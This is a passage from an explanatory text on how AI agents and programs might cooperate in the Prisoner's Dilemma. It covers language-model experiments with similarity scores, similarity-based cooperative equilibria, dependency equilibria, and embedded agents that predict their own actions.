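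Other results suggest that the models were partly reacting to the word "similar". Gemma 4 almost stopped cooperating when the prompt described the same score as a percentage of difference. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

In another test, the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to the two agents. Such a score is unrelated to how either agent decides, yet Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored it, though at a score of 100% DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

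The similarity score also depends on what is measured. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' answers to several sets of questions and let the models play each other with the resulting scores. Scores from difficult academic questions led to an average payoff of 1.02, close to the payoff for mutual defection. Scores from moral questions led to 1.73. When the models instead judged their own similarity after reading each other's academic answers and reasoning, the average was 1.62.

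None of these scores directly measures b, the probability that the other player would make the same switch in this game. Two models can agree on most moral questions and still reason differently about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kundu and colleagues leave open whether a rational player should follow their equilibrium, since a causal decision theorist would defect whatever the value of b.

### Programs that see how different they are

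*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) avoids the dispute over evidence by studying the people who submit the programs. Each program sees a number that measures how different the two programs are, and then chooses an action. Changing one's program changes the number the other program sees, so even a causal reasoner can have a reason to submit a program that cooperates.

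In the simplest example, each program has a threshold θ and receives a number equal to the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn independently for each program. It cooperates if this number is at most its own θ. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4. The distance is 1/4, so the first program cooperates with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 1/2.

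If both thresholds are 1, both programs always cooperate, and this is a Nash equilibrium. A player who lowers their threshold by a small amount d makes their own program 2d less likely to cooperate, because the threshold falls and the measured difference rises. The other program becomes d less likely to cooperate. With the payoffs above, the player gains 2d from defecting more often and loses 2d from the other program's defections, so the change brings no benefit. If the benefit of the other's cooperation were more than 2, the change would make the player worse off.

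The same calculation works for any shared threshold between 0 and 1, so mutual cooperation can occur with any probability in equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so this game always has at least one.

Noise makes cooperation possible between programs that tolerate some difference. A short calculation, original to this text, shows that such programs are easy to exploit without noise. Suppose both thresholds are 1 and one player lowers theirs to 0.4. The distance between the programs is then 0.6, so that player's program defects while the other still cooperates. Without noise, the only cooperative equilibrium has both thresholds at exactly 0, so each program cooperates only with an exact match. With uniform noise, each small reduction in one player's threshold makes the other program slightly less likely to cooperate, which removes the gain from lowering it.

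The results in this example depend on the shape of the noise distribution but not its scale, because multiplying both the noise and the thresholds by ten leaves the results unchanged. With normally distributed noise and the payoffs above, the equilibria are the pairs of equal thresholds at or below the peak of the distribution, so each program cooperates at most half the time. No finite threshold can guarantee cooperation when the noise has no upper limit.

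Noise that hides differences is more harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a difference measure that reads 0 with probability 1 − p, regardless of the programs. A program that always defects then gains 1 compared with full cooperation, but the other program stops cooperating only with probability p, which lowers the defector's expected payoff by 2p. Full cooperation therefore requires p to be at least 1/2.

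In general, any outcome that gives each player at least their minimax payoff can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference. This is the same limit as in program equilibrium. Many of these measures are artificial. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a stronger result for symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to both payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for copies, and gives no information when it is high, an equilibrium gives both players equal payoffs unless another equilibrium is better for one player and no worse for the other.

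Oesterheld and colleagues trained neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. When two randomly initialised networks took turns learning to respond to each other, all 26 runs ended at or very near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first trained to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

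### Dependency equilibria

The b-similarity equilibrium uses a single number to describe the relation between two players. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had earlier proposed the dependency equilibrium, which allows any correlation between the players' actions.

A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of actions in which every action that a player takes with positive probability has at least as high a conditional expected payoff for that player as any other action. Conditional probabilities aren't defined for actions that a player never takes. The definition therefore uses a sequence of distributions that give every pair positive probability and converge to the equilibrium distribution, and it compares the limits of the conditional expected payoffs.

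Every finite game has a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one. If the players act independently, one player's action carries no information about the other's, so the conditional payoffs are the ordinary ones. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is also a dependency equilibrium. In a suitable sequence of joint distributions, each player almost always cooperates, but a player who defects almost always meets another defector.

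The next two examples are original to this text. In the version of rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of t for ties, suppose the players always choose the same action, with each of the three equally likely. Every action then has a conditional payoff of t, so this is a dependency equilibrium, although the game has no b-similarity equilibrium at any intermediate b. The correlation is part of the solution in a dependency equilibrium, whereas in a b-similarity equilibrium b fixes in advance how likely the other player is to follow a switch.

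The freedom to choose the correlation can also produce strange results. In Matching Pennies, suppose the players both show Heads half the time and both show Tails the other half, so Even always wins. Odd gets 0 given either action and so has no reason to prefer one, which makes this a dependency equilibrium too. Odd could guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing an independent coin, but under the definition Odd can't break the correlation. It is easy to prove that dependency equilibria exist, but one still needs a reason to believe in a particular correlation.

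Meulemans and colleagues report that Spohn considers these equilibria rational, not just a better description of how people behave. Spohn's argument relies on a theory in which the players' decision processes may be causally linked.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues derive the correlation from an agent's beliefs about the world. An ordinary Bayesian player treats its own strategy as separate from the environment it has beliefs about. The embedded agents in their paper consider complete "universes" that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. An agent's own choice can then change its beliefs about the other players, as evidential decision theory requires.

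They define two solution concepts, building on Spohn's idea and on earlier work by Kalai and Lehrer:

- In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each agent's strategy is a best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with the others'.
- In an **embedded equilibrium**, the strategies are optimal given the similarities that really exist between the agents.

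Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, their play converges to a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to any small error ε. Here, a grain of truth means that each agent gives positive prior probability to the actual universe, including its own behaviour. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires additional conditions.

The first result again needs a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the agents who reason about it. Meulemans and colleagues construct one that includes every computable universe, using a prediction model that can make consistent predictions about agents that use the same model. They prove that such a model exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

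Their prior gives simpler universes more weight. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because the description can reuse much of the first agent's program for the second. The agents therefore expect others to resemble them to some degree before they have observed anything.

Accurate predictions may not reveal how similar two agents are, as an example original to this text illustrates. Suppose two exact copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma above repeatedly and care only about the current round. Each believes that if it cooperated, the other would do so with probability 0.4. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 0.8, which is less than the 1 each expects from defecting, so both defect in every round. They always predict each other's actions correctly, and each responds optimally to its beliefs. But the true probability is 1, so both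 would earn 2 by cooperating. Neither copy can detect the mistake from the record of moves, because it would see the same record if it were playing against a program that always defects.
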